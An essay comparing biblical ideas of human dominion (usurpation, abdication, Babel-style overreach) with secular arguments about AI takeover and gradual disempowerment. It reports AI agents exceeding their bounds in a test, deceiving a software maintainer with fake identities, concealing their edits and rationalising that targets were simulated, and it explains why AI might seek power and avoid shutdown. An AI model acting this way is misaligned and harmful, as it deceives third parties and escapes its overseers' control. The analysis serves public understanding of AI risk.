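# What Theological Accounts of Humans Losing Their Rule Add to Secular Arguments about AI Loss of Control

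## Human dominion in Genesis and the fear of losing control of AI

Some religious writers describe advanced AI as a threat to the rule over creation that God gives humans in Genesis 1. AI risk researchers describe a similar danger in secular terms when they warn that people may lose the ability to direct the systems they build. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article for the Church of God International, a small American denomination, Mike James recalls that God told humans to have dominion over the other creatures. He warns that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every kind of intellectual work, could "have dominion over us". Most of the writers who argue this way are Christian, and they draw on ideas about human rule that are much older than computers.

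### Dominion and the image of God

Dominion is the rule over other creatures that human beings hold from God and for which they answer to God. The main text is Genesis 1:26-28, where God says, "Let us make human beings in our image, after our likeness," and gives them dominion over the fish, the birds, the tame and wild animals and everything that crawls. He then blesses them and tells them to multiply, fill the earth and subdue it. Psalm 8 is a poem on the same theme. The speaker looks at the night sky, wonders why God should care about anything as small as a human being, and answers that God has made humans "little less than a god" and put the animals under their feet. *Psalm 8*, in the annotated Bible of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), notes that the speaker feels human smallness first and then the royal dignity, which is a gift.

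Ancient kings put up statues of themselves in conquered lands to represent their authority there. The CBHD, a Christian centre for bioethics, cites an inscription that describes one such statue as the king's "image" and "likeness", in words related to the Hebrew ones in Genesis. The biblical scholar J. Richard Middleton (2015), in *Image of God*, thinks a different custom matters more. Egyptians and Mesopotamians called the king himself the image of a god, and believed that the god governed the nation through him, much as they believed a god was present in a temple statue. Genesis gives the king's title to everyone, male and female. According to the notes in the USCCB's *Genesis, Chapter 1*, other literature of the time treated ordinary people as slaves whom the gods had made for menial work. The same notes point out that kings in the Bible had restricted powers and prophets could rebuke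 them, so the royal language in Genesis does not give humans unlimited power.

Critics have long objected that talk of ruling and subduing excuses violence and the ruin of the natural world. Middleton replies that the God of Genesis 1, the model for human rule, creates without violence and shares power with creatures. He also argues that the verbs originally meant no more than hard work in farming, herding and the crafts, and that people took them as a licence to exploit nature only after the seventeenth century. This is a good answer about what the text meant, but it is less helpful for settling what dominion has meant to the people who later claimed it.

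Genesis says that God made humans in his image, which Christian theologians call the *imago Dei*, but does not define the term. Interpreters have given three main answers. The oldest and most enduring identifies the image with a capacity, usually reason; Augustine found it in memory, understanding and will. The second, which owes most to the twentieth-century theologian Karl Barth, identifies it with relationship, because God can address humans, they can respond, and they live in relation to one another. The third, the functional interpretation, identifies it with the task of ruling on God's behalf. Rafael Amo Usanos and Farrugia (2026), in *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age*, report that the theologian Noreen Herzfeld summarises the three as to be, to encounter and to do. They are drawn to a fourth answer, on which the image is a calling that humans will fulfil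 only in their future with God. This answer is called eschatological, after eschatology, the teaching about the end of history, which in Christianity includes Christ's return.

Support for these answers divides partly by profession. Marius Dorobantu explains in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the capacity view has few adherents left, because biologists have found most of the supposedly unique human faculties, at least in part, in other animals. Theologians tend to favour the relational view. Middleton, a leading defender of the functional view, reports that most biblical scholars share it, but he also names dissenters, including James Barr, who held that Genesis deliberately leaves the image unspecified.

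The functional interpretation is the one that makes a loss of rule a theological problem. If machines ran the world, humans would still reason, as the capacity view requires, and still love and pray, as the relational view requires. But if the image *is* the ruling, then a humanity that no longer rules has lost what made it God's image, or at least the use of it. Dorobantu asks what would remain of humanity's claim to be special if AI proved a better steward of creation than people have been, which would not be hard given factory farming and a heating climate. Whether that AI would then bear the image itself is a further dispute. He also doubts that the change would need a violent rebellion, since people already let algorithms make decisions for them because it is convenient.

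A similar difficulty arises without AI. *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (Lumbreras 2022) reports an objection from disability theologians that if the image of God is a job, people who cannot do the job seem to bear less of the image. Defenders of the functional view can answer that holding an office is different from performing it, so a deputy who falls ill is still a deputy. Genesis gives this answer some support, because humans remain in God's image after they have sinned (9:6). If the answer works for people with disabilities, it should also ease the worry that humans displaced by AI would bear less of the image.

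### Loss of control, takeover and gradual disempowerment

The secular vocabulary is newer, and its definitions are still changing. Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that shape their future. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses nearly the same verbs, "direct, modify, or shut down". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a large international panel of experts, adds that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

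AI takeover is loss of control in which AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes. The usual account starts from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes the conventional scenarios as sudden, large-scale events in which AI systems seize control.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control in small steps, without anyone seizing power, as institutions come to depend more on AI and less on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as an alternative to the takeover story. In this scenario, humans end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

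Either could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some of those surveyed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to supervise, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Takeover is active, while gradual disempowerment is largely passive, though it fits that category only loosely.

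*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Ze Shen Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most of this literature for never explaining what control is. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, enough disruption can make humans lose control without AI gaining any. In theology, too, humans can lose dominion without another ruler gaining it, although religious writers usually picture it passing from one ruler to another.

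### Who gave the rule, and to whom

Secular accounts of losing control of AI involve two parties, humans and AI. Humans have all or most of the control, and AI may come to have it instead. Accounts based on Genesis add a third party, God, who grants humans the rule they hold. In these accounts, AI is something humans have made.

If humans hold their power as stewards for God, they seem less free to give it away. Unlike an owner, a steward may not give away the house he looks after, even to someone who would look after it better, because it was never his. So a transfer of power to AI that left everyone richer and safer could still be wrong on the theological account, whereas a secular critic would have to show that it harmed somebody or that people had not agreed to it. The two accounts overlap, since a secular writer can also hold that the present generation answers to later ones for how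 it uses its power. But the secular account has no equivalent of a God who granted that power and could take it back.

A 2026 essay on AI and humanity from The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, treats filling and subduing the earth as a serious task because God gives it and holds humans answerable for it. On this view, a chatbot is not answerable to anyone. If it urges somebody toward suicide, its developers retrain it, but they cannot punish it because it has no liberty or money to lose. It would follow that AI could do all the work of dominion without ever holding dominion. That may be right about who rightfully holds dominion, but a machine that answers to nobody could still leave the rightful holders powerless.

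The third party could also be a helper rather than a rival. In *AI and the Creation Mandate*, the New Testament scholar Michael Bird asks how AI might help people carry out the command in Genesis, and mentions that he already uses it to summarise documents and draft outlines. In the secular literature, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts delegated control, in which a system acts on its own according to its prediction of what humans would approve of, as a form of control. People who delegate to a machine still rule, provided they can overrule and dismiss it. Both the theological and secular accounts need that condition, and most of the disagreement between them is about how people would lose this ability.

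### Usurpation, abdication and overreach

Religious writers describe the loss of human rule in three ways. The names below are only labels for sorting their arguments, and no school of theologians uses them. Each way fits a biblical story by analogy, though none of the stories is about dominion over animals.

On the usurpation reading, AI, which humans made, seizes the rule that belongs to them. The model for this is the parable of the tenants in Mark 12. A man plants a vineyard, lets it to tenants and goes away. When he sends servants for his share of the crop, the tenants beat some and kill others, and when he sends his son, they kill him too, hoping to get the inheritance. Applying the parable to AI puts AI in the place of the human tenants and humans in the place of the owner, who stands for God, although on the Genesis account humans are tenants themselves. Other writers use the devil's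 rebellion instead. In *Tools, Not Taskmasters*, the pastor who writes as pastormiles reads Isaiah 14 as Lucifer's plan to seize the authority that God had delegated to humans.

On the abdication reading, humans hand over a rule they were charged to exercise themselves. In 1 Samuel 8, the elders of Israel ask the prophet Samuel for a king like those of other nations, to govern them and fight their battles. God tells Samuel that the people are rejecting God as their king. Samuel warns them that a king will take their sons for his chariots, their daughters for his kitchens, the best of their fields, and a tenth of their grain and flocks. They still insist on a king, without being deceived or forced, and they get one.

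In the overreach reading, humans lose what they had by reaching for powers that are not theirs, so the reading needs no rival or successor. In the Babel story in Genesis 11, people who share one language start building a city and a tower that will reach the heavens. They want to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered over the earth. God confuses their speech, and they scatter.

The three readings are compatible, since a company might overreach in building a system, the public might hand it most decisions, and the system might seize the rest. James moves within a few lines from the dominion of Genesis 1 to Satan's attempt to usurp God's place and then to Babel. But the readings locate the fault differently and so call for different remedies. If AI is a usurper, the immediate fault lies with the machine, or with makers who built what they could not control, and the remedy is stronger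 control over it. Those who think a machine cannot be accountable will have to blame the makers. Better control does little to prevent abdication, because a perfectly obedient AI is the easiest kind to hand decisions to. People would have to keep doing the work of ruling. For a critic of overreach, the mistake comes earlier, in the decision to build, and the remedy is restraint. Such a critic may even distrust technical safety research if it makes building the system look safe.

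Comparing these readings with the secular accounts raises three questions. First, what does the theology clarify about the loss that talk of control leaves vague? Second, what does it assume, above all about providence, meaning God's continuing government of the world toward his purposes, and about whether the loss is bound to happen? Third, do people who see AI in these theological terms become more or less willing to support safety work, the research, regulation and restraint intended to prevent catastrophic harm from AI?

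## Usurpation compared with AI takeover

In the usurpation reading, God entrusted rule over the earth to humans. An AI that came to rule in their place would hold power that neither God nor humans had given it. Its rule would therefore wrong both the humans who lost their office and the God who appointed them.

The argument matters only if AI might seize power, and some preachers support that claim by saying what AI wants. In a sermon on the end times, Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, warned his congregation that "AI wants to be God". *AI Has a God Problem*, by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Tim Higgins (2026), reports that church members had been asking Hutchinson about AI, and that in about fifty years of preaching he has not seen greater anxiety about anything, including war and the economy.

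The pastor pastormiles, who reads Isaiah 14 as Lucifer's bid for human rule, is more guarded, arguing that a machine can do Lucifer's work without intending anything and calling such a system Luciferian by function. The pastor's test is whether a system extends people's ability to rule creation or transfers rule over people to itself or its owners. A drafting tool for writers passes this test, while one that scores people's behaviour and decides what they may access fails it.

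Hutchinson attributes the machine's seizure of power to its ambition, while pastormiles attributes it to the people who design and deploy the machine. The secular argument about AI takeover doesn't depend on either explanation.

### The takeover argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument in six premises and assigned a probability to each. Later writers still use these premises, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sorts its evidence under closely related claims. Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that make and carry out plans, model with reasonable accuracy how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.

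| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look good enough to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
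| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on the premises above it, so the chance that all six are true is the product of these probabilities, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%.

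The third and fifth premises lower the estimate most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a capable system that would never seek power, whatever the conditions. But a system only has to behave well in the conditions it will actually meet, and he thought that might be much easier, partly because testing would expose many faults before the system was used. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than disempowering everyone. Governments and companies would have strong reasons to act long before that happened.

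Carlsmith cautioned readers against giving his figures much weight, and both their size and the way he framed them are open to dispute. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that he considered how catastrophe might come about rather than what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. Under the second framing, many things must go right for us to be safe, so the risk looks higher. Carlsmith conceded that a long chain of premises can push an estimate down, and that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. He also acknowledged a bias toward higher estimates, since most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

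### Seeking power without wanting to rule

Carlsmith's account differs most from the story of Lucifer in its explanation of why an AI would seek power. Power is useful for almost any goal. Suppose a company tells a capable system to find a cure for a disease. More computing power would let it run more experiments, money would buy laboratory time, and influence over officials would speed up approval. It also cannot find the cure if somebody switches it off. A system that plans well and understands its situation therefore has some reason to acquire these things and to avoid being stopped, whatever its goal.

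This explanation doesn't require pride or envy. Carlsmith says an AI could harm humans without feeling anything like hatred of them, because it may be enough that they are in its way or competing with it for resources. His three properties don't include consciousness either. The Lucifer of Isaiah 14, who declares "I will" five times, wants the throne for its own sake, whereas for the system in Carlsmith's argument, control over people is a means to another goal, such as a cure, a profit or a high score.

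Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. An AI system that seeks power, unlike an ordinary industrial accident, would work against the people trying to contain it. The religious image of an adversary is apt in that limited respect.

But the reasoning shows only that power is often useful, and a system may still not pursue it. A system whose goals extend only a few minutes ahead has little use for money. One that predicts it will be caught may achieve more of its goals by not seeking power. A system that does try may fail, since money, computing power and physical infrastructure are hard to seize when people are watching for attempts.

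### The July 2026 incident

An incident in July 2026 provides a small test of both accounts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models an exercise to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models worked as agents, carrying out many steps without supervision. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

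In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve without going out of bounds. Agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain what happened. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task and that the deception was a by-product.

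The model might be excused if it thought everyone involved was part of the simulation, so AISI tested this by replaying the scenario in simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), adds that the model often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Newer Claude models, from the company that made Mythos 5, attacked less in AISI's replays, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know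 how much their behaviour has improved.

### What the evidence does to Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's first two premises now look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Companies are building agents that plan over many steps, and in the July runs an agent identified whose approval it needed and tried to get it by deceit. Setting both premises at 100% and leaving the other four unchanged raises the product of all six probabilities from about 5% to about 10%.

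Evidence is mixed on the third premise, that it is difficult to build systems that stay within bounds. In another set of cyber tests, AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not cheat more. AISI thinks training methods matter a great deal, which is encouraging because developers can change them. Yet AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that a newer OpenAI model carried out such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

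Other searches for bad behaviour have found little. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no case of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million records of its models' activity. The scan found four incidents, all already known to the company, in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and it found nothing else as serious. In all four, the model was working from false information that it was in a simulation without internet access.

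None of this comes near the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise, and nothing so far tests the fifth. The July incident could support Carlsmith's more hopeful passages. He expected early failures to act as warning shots and provoke corrections, and AISI has responded by restricting internet access and building monitoring that can block an agent while it runs. It is unclear whether such corrections will keep up as the systems become more capable. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

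### Dishonesty, disobedience and rebellion

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This moral language is useful because it identifies a victim, the maintainer whom the fake people were meant to fool, and makes it harder to dismiss the episode as a software fault. The word can serve this purpose even for readers who think dishonesty requires a mind, since the model produced false statements that would get the maintainer to act as the task required.

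Rebellion is a stronger charge, because a rebel rejects somebody's authority. The theologian Vinay Samuel comes close to making it. Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* reports that he linked cases of AI systems acting outside their designers' rules to the Bible's account of human disobedience. The comparison fits the July incident badly, because Adam broke an explicit command from God, while AISI had not told its agents to leave strangers on the internet alone. AISI had assumed that models with safety training would not need that instruction.

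The Bible has a better match in 2 Samuel 18. King David's son Absalom has seized the throne, and David sends his general Joab to put down the revolt, with orders to deal gently with Absalom. Joab wins the war but kills Absalom. Absalom is the usurper, while Joab is a loyal servant who gets David what he wanted by means David had forbidden. Mythos 5 behaved more like Joab, although nobody had given it so clear an order.

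Talk of rebellion also draws attention away from the people in charge. Several AI companies had reported incidents by August 2026, and news coverage tended to treat them as a single story. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the failures were different. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so deliberately. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said, a point that is easy to miss when the incidents are described as rebellion.

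### Can something without a will usurp?

Many Christians deny that a machine could have a mind. pastormiles argues that AI has no soul, consciousness or capacity to choose, and Samuel agrees that it cannot become conscious in the way humans are. If usurping requires a will, then AI cannot usurp anything, and a believer might conclude that nobody needs to worry about an AI takeover. That conclusion is easy to draw, especially for someone who has heard the danger described as a machine that wants to be God. Neither writer draws it, and Samuel warns that technology is in danger of ruling the people it was meant to serve.

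The step depends on an ambiguity in the word "will", which can refer to moral responsibility, conscious desire, or the ability to pursue a goal by choosing means to it. A chess program has only the last of these, and it still beats people who have all three. Carlsmith's argument requires only that ability. pastormiles cites the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer can handle symbols perfectly without understanding any of them. Even if Searle was right and Mythos 5 understood nothing it wrote, the maintainer still had to deal with the fake people.

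Even the word "usurp" can still apply in a weaker sense. If courtiers put the wrong child on a throne, the child holds it without right but has done nothing wrong. An AI without a will could also hold power without right, and the guilt would belong to the people who built it or let it take over. That is close to pastormiles's own position, and it is reasonable as a view about blame.

pastormiles's claim that AI "executes the goals of its designers and deployers" is less reliable as a prediction. It suggests that AI will be as good or as bad as they are. AISI's researchers wanted their data found but did not want anyone deceived. The agent pursued the goal they had set and ignored limits they had taken for granted. If systems can do that, their owners' good intentions will not be enough, and a church that judges AI only by those intentions will miss part of the danger.

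### Worship instead of revolt

A different objection accepts that AI is dangerous but denies that revolt is the main danger. In *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), James McGrath, a New Testament scholar who blogs as religionprof, worries that people will treat the work of their own hands as divine, rather than that AI "will become sentient and rebel". A week later, in *Agentic AI Apocalypse?*, he added that AI agents are not Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and pointed instead to the humans who control them.

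McGrath's wording recalls the biblical attack on idols. Psalm 115 mocks statues of silver and gold as the work of human hands, with mouths that cannot speak and feet that cannot walk. An idol in these texts has no power of its own, and all the harm comes from its worshippers. This is a fair description of much present-day AI. Someone who treats a chatbot's answers as revelation is misled mainly by their own reverence. People who revere a system may also hand decisions to it willingly, in which case it gains control without seizing it.

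The prophets' contempt for idols included a reassurance. Jeremiah 10 compares idols to scarecrows in a cucumber field and tells Israel not to fear them, because they can do no harm. The prophets never had to consider an idol that could act, so their reassurance does not extend to an AI agent, which is also made by human hands but can write code, open accounts and send messages.

The two fears are compatible. Carlsmith lists persuasion and social influence among the ways a system could gain power, and people who thought a system was divine would be easy for it to persuade and slow to switch it off. McGrath is right that sentience and rebellion are the wrong things to fear, but the takeover argument does not depend on sentience, and it requires rebellion only in the sense that a system acts against what people want.

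### Power without a title

The usurpation reading offers an account of legitimacy, which Carlsmith's argument lacks. Carlsmith says he is not claiming that humans have a "deep right to power" over the systems they build. He objects to people losing power by accident, before they understand what is at stake, and he allows that they might one day rightly choose to share it. His sixth premise therefore depends on what the new rulers would do. Someone who expected AI to run the world well could accept the first five premises and reject the last.

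A usurper's rule is wrong even if the usurper governs well. In 2 Kings 11, Athaliah kills the royal family of Judah and reigns for six years while the one surviving heir, a small boy, stays hidden in the temple. The writer still treats the boy as the true king. An AI that governed securely, even kindly, would be in Athaliah's position. This could matter in a case Carlsmith considers, where people cannot dislodge a misaligned system and settle for sharing power with it. On the usurpation reading, the settlement might be prudent, but it would give the AI no right to its power, and humans would keep their claim to recover that power.

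Much of this argument does not depend on God, since anyone who thinks that rulers need the consent of the ruled can also call Athaliah's reign illegitimate. The theological version also has its own difficulty, because the Bible does not always side with the ruler who has lost power. In Daniel 2, the prophet tells Nebuchadnezzar, the foreign king who conquered Jerusalem, that God has put people, animals and birds into his hand, which is very nearly the dominion of Genesis 1. So an AI's seizure of power would not by itself prove that God rejected its rule. To distinguish AI from Nebuchadnezzar, who was human, Christians would also have to claim that God reserves this dominion for human beings, whom he made in his image.

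The reading is more often a hindrance when it comes to motive. People who expect a proud machine will watch for hostility, and a polite, hard-working one will reassure them. The agent in the July runs was working hard on its assigned job. More useful warning signs are that a system exceeds its limits during ordinary work, conceals what it has done, or finds poor reasons to believe that nobody real will be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues single out the last sign because a model that gives invalid justifications for its actions may be harder to monitor.

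## Abdication compared with gradual disempowerment

An AI system that seizes power has to overcome people who want to keep that power. In the abdication reading, humans hand over their rule themselves, although as stewards they have no right to. Similarly, a judge who lets a brilliant friend write her verdicts has failed in her duty, even if the verdicts improve.

### Delegation and abdication

The Bible approves of some delegation. In Exodus 18, Moses spends all day settling the Israelites' disputes while people wait. His father-in-law, Jethro, warns that he will wear himself out, and advises him to appoint judges for the ordinary cases and keep the hard ones for himself. Moses does so and remains in charge. In the parable of the talents in Matthew 25, a servant buries the money his master left with him, and the master tells him he should at least have given it to the bankers.

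In *What Artificial Intelligence Can't Replace*, Douglas (2026) distinguishes delegation to AI from abdication. Delegation means giving AI the tasks it does well, such as processing data or producing drafts for a person to review. Abdication means handing over decisions that belong to people as bearers of God's image, which for Douglas include moral judgment, spiritual care, the pursuit of justice and the formation of character. A Catholic parish paper, *Artificial Intelligence: Bias, Usefulness, and the Limits of Moral Delegation*, also rules out entrusting moral judgment to AI, and mentions that AI helped write the paper.

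Both writers sort decisions by kind, but another test is whether people can regain control of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a secular analysis, counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost effective influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. A country that left criminal sentencing to AI for a year would not meet this definition if it could still end the experiment, whereas Douglas would presumably object from the start. His test is easier to apply early because it doesn't require predicting whether people will recover a lost skill. But it requires agreement on which decisions belong to people, and he gives little argument for his list beyond saying that computers cannot exercise wisdom or bear responsibility.

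### The request for a king

The elders who ask for a king in 1 Samuel 8 have a real grievance. Samuel is old, and the sons he appointed as judges take bribes. *No King for You!*, a commentary from Southern Methodist University, says the people were right to reject the sons. The request begins as a complaint about corrupt officials, and corruption is also a common reason for preferring an algorithm to a human official.

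In USCCB's *1 Samuel, Chapter 8*, Samuel lists what a king will take from the people and ends with the warning "you will become his slaves". He adds that when they cry out because of the king they chose, God will not answer them. The people still insist on a king, though Samuel has warned them of a loss they may be unable to reverse, as well as of high taxes and conscription.

In this story, the people initiate the move to kingship. Working Preacher's *Second Sunday after Pentecost* contrasts this with the prologue to the law code of Hammurabi, king of Babylon, in which the gods call him by name to rule. Elsewhere in the ancient Near East, kingship came from the gods. The people's initiative makes the story a good match for a society that adopts AI because its members keep asking for more of it.

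The match is imperfect because the Israelites are exchanging God for another ruler, and never held the office themselves. Anyone who applies the story to dominion has to add that giving away an office also rejects the one who granted it. That is a reasonable claim, but it does not appear in 1 Samuel.

The Bible is also less hostile to kings than this chapter suggests. Deuteronomy 17 allows Israel a king if God chooses him and he is an Israelite. He must not accumulate horses, wives or silver, and he must keep a copy of the law and read it. According to the USCCB's notes, the editors of 1 Samuel put two or three different perspectives on Saul's selection side by side. Read with Deuteronomy, the story is a better argument against handing over unlimited power than against handing over any power at all. A Christian could accept AI that works under strict laws and still refuse it the powers Samuel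 describes.

### How institutions stop needing people

People visibly steer governments and markets through voting and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a less visible influence may matter more, because these institutions cannot run without people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Companies need workers and customers, and most customers can pay only because they earn wages. Even a culture needs living people to pass it on, so customs that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. This dependence limited how badly institutions could treat people and still survive, though it did not make them kind.

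AI could remove the need for human labour. About 60% of US national income goes to pay for labour, a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, that money goes elsewhere, and businesses have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Companies that keep careful human oversight lose ground to rivals that drop it. As companies and workers come to expect automation, they also stop investing in human skills, which makes automation harder to avoid. The early stages may look like good news. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

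Governments would change for similar reasons. Rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to give them less say. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could be in the same position. If AI also ran the police and army, the government would no longer need officers who might refuse an order. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. In culture, AI could supply most of the stories, advice and companionship. A destructive ideology could keep spreading through machines even after it had harmed its human followers.

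Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one sphere to rescue another could make things worse. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy things, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state also polices AI-made media to protect the public, it gains power over what the public hears. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising that favour more automation.

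Gradual disempowerment does not require any single AI system to disobey anyone. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) demonstrates a small-scale version in simulated grid worlds, where an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the space. When the assistant could intervene directly, it reduced the bystander's power in 96% of the environments if its objective was to infer and pursue the user's goal, and in 27% if its objective was to increase the user's power to act. A simulated grid is far simpler than an economy, but the experiment shows that an assistant serving one person loyally can disempower another, and that the designer's choice of objective greatly affects how often this happens.

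### Objections and measurements

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, argues that most people could lose their power in this scenario, but shareholders, company heads and leaders of states would keep theirs. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the AI's human owners. The author guesses that a world in which AI does what its developers intend but every human loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A few dozen leaders with truthful AI advisers would see the danger and could agree to avoid it.

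This is a good objection to the claim that *everyone* loses power, but it offers little comfort to anyone who isn't a leader or a large shareholder. Genesis gives dominion to humankind in general, so rule by a few dozen owners would be a loss on the theological account too. The author also describes how the owners might fail. If people prefer AI that flatters them, they may stop asking for AI that tells them the truth, and then even rich investors would depend on systems that do not quite serve them. The notes describe this version, in which AI is mildly misaligned but does not seek power, as possibly plausible.

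Critics also disagree about timing. The same notes suggest leaving much of the problem for later, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their reason to look after citizens. Norway has great oil wealth and an accountable government, but it built its democracy before it found the oil. Its example shows that a rentier economy need not ruin a democracy, and it also supports acting early.

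*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a corporate form for AI agents, replies that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to survive, but doubt they would still change much. One reason for doubt, according to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), is that when AI systems allocate resources quickly, human deliberation looks like an expensive bottleneck, and institutions cut it without malice.

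Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios leave out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he objects that they include feedback that worsens the risk but none that slows it, so society in them moves toward disaster without serious resistance. He expects people to organise against AI as well as for it, and trends to stall or reverse. Opposition can lose, but a forecast that omits it makes the outcome look more certain than it is.

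In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over decisions that ought to express the user's values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Other users sent romantic messages exactly as the AI had written them, and some later regretted it.

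In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common, though this may reflect a change in who was sending feedback. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could show a weakness in training AI on short-term preferences, or "a robust human desire to defer". If the second explanation is right, the elders who asked for a king were acting on a common human desire. But the study measures individual conversations, so it provides little evidence about whether people are losing influence over legislatures or labour markets. Sharma and colleagues also note that deferring to someone does not by itself disempower a person.

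### A benefits office over ten years

Suppose a government department decides 500,000 disability claims a year. It starts with 500 caseworkers, who each handle 1,000 claims. If they work 1,600 hours a year, they can spend just over an hour and a half on each claim. Ten years later, the law still requires a human official to approve every decision, but only 20 officials do so. Each signs off on 25,000 decisions a year and has less than four minutes for each. The AI that now assesses the claims makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did, and claimants wait days instead of months.

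| Year | What changes | Abdication reading | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI summarises medical files and caseworkers decide | Legitimate help | No loss |
| 3 | AI recommends a decision, and caseworkers must justify any disagreement in writing | Caseworkers begin to give up their judgment | Human judgment starts to look like a cost |
| 6 | AI decides ordinary claims, and the department stops training caseworkers | The department has handed over its office | The state needs fewer people who could object |
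| 10 | Twenty officials approve everything | The fault is complete, even if the decisions are good | A permanent loss, if nobody can realistically regain influence over the system |

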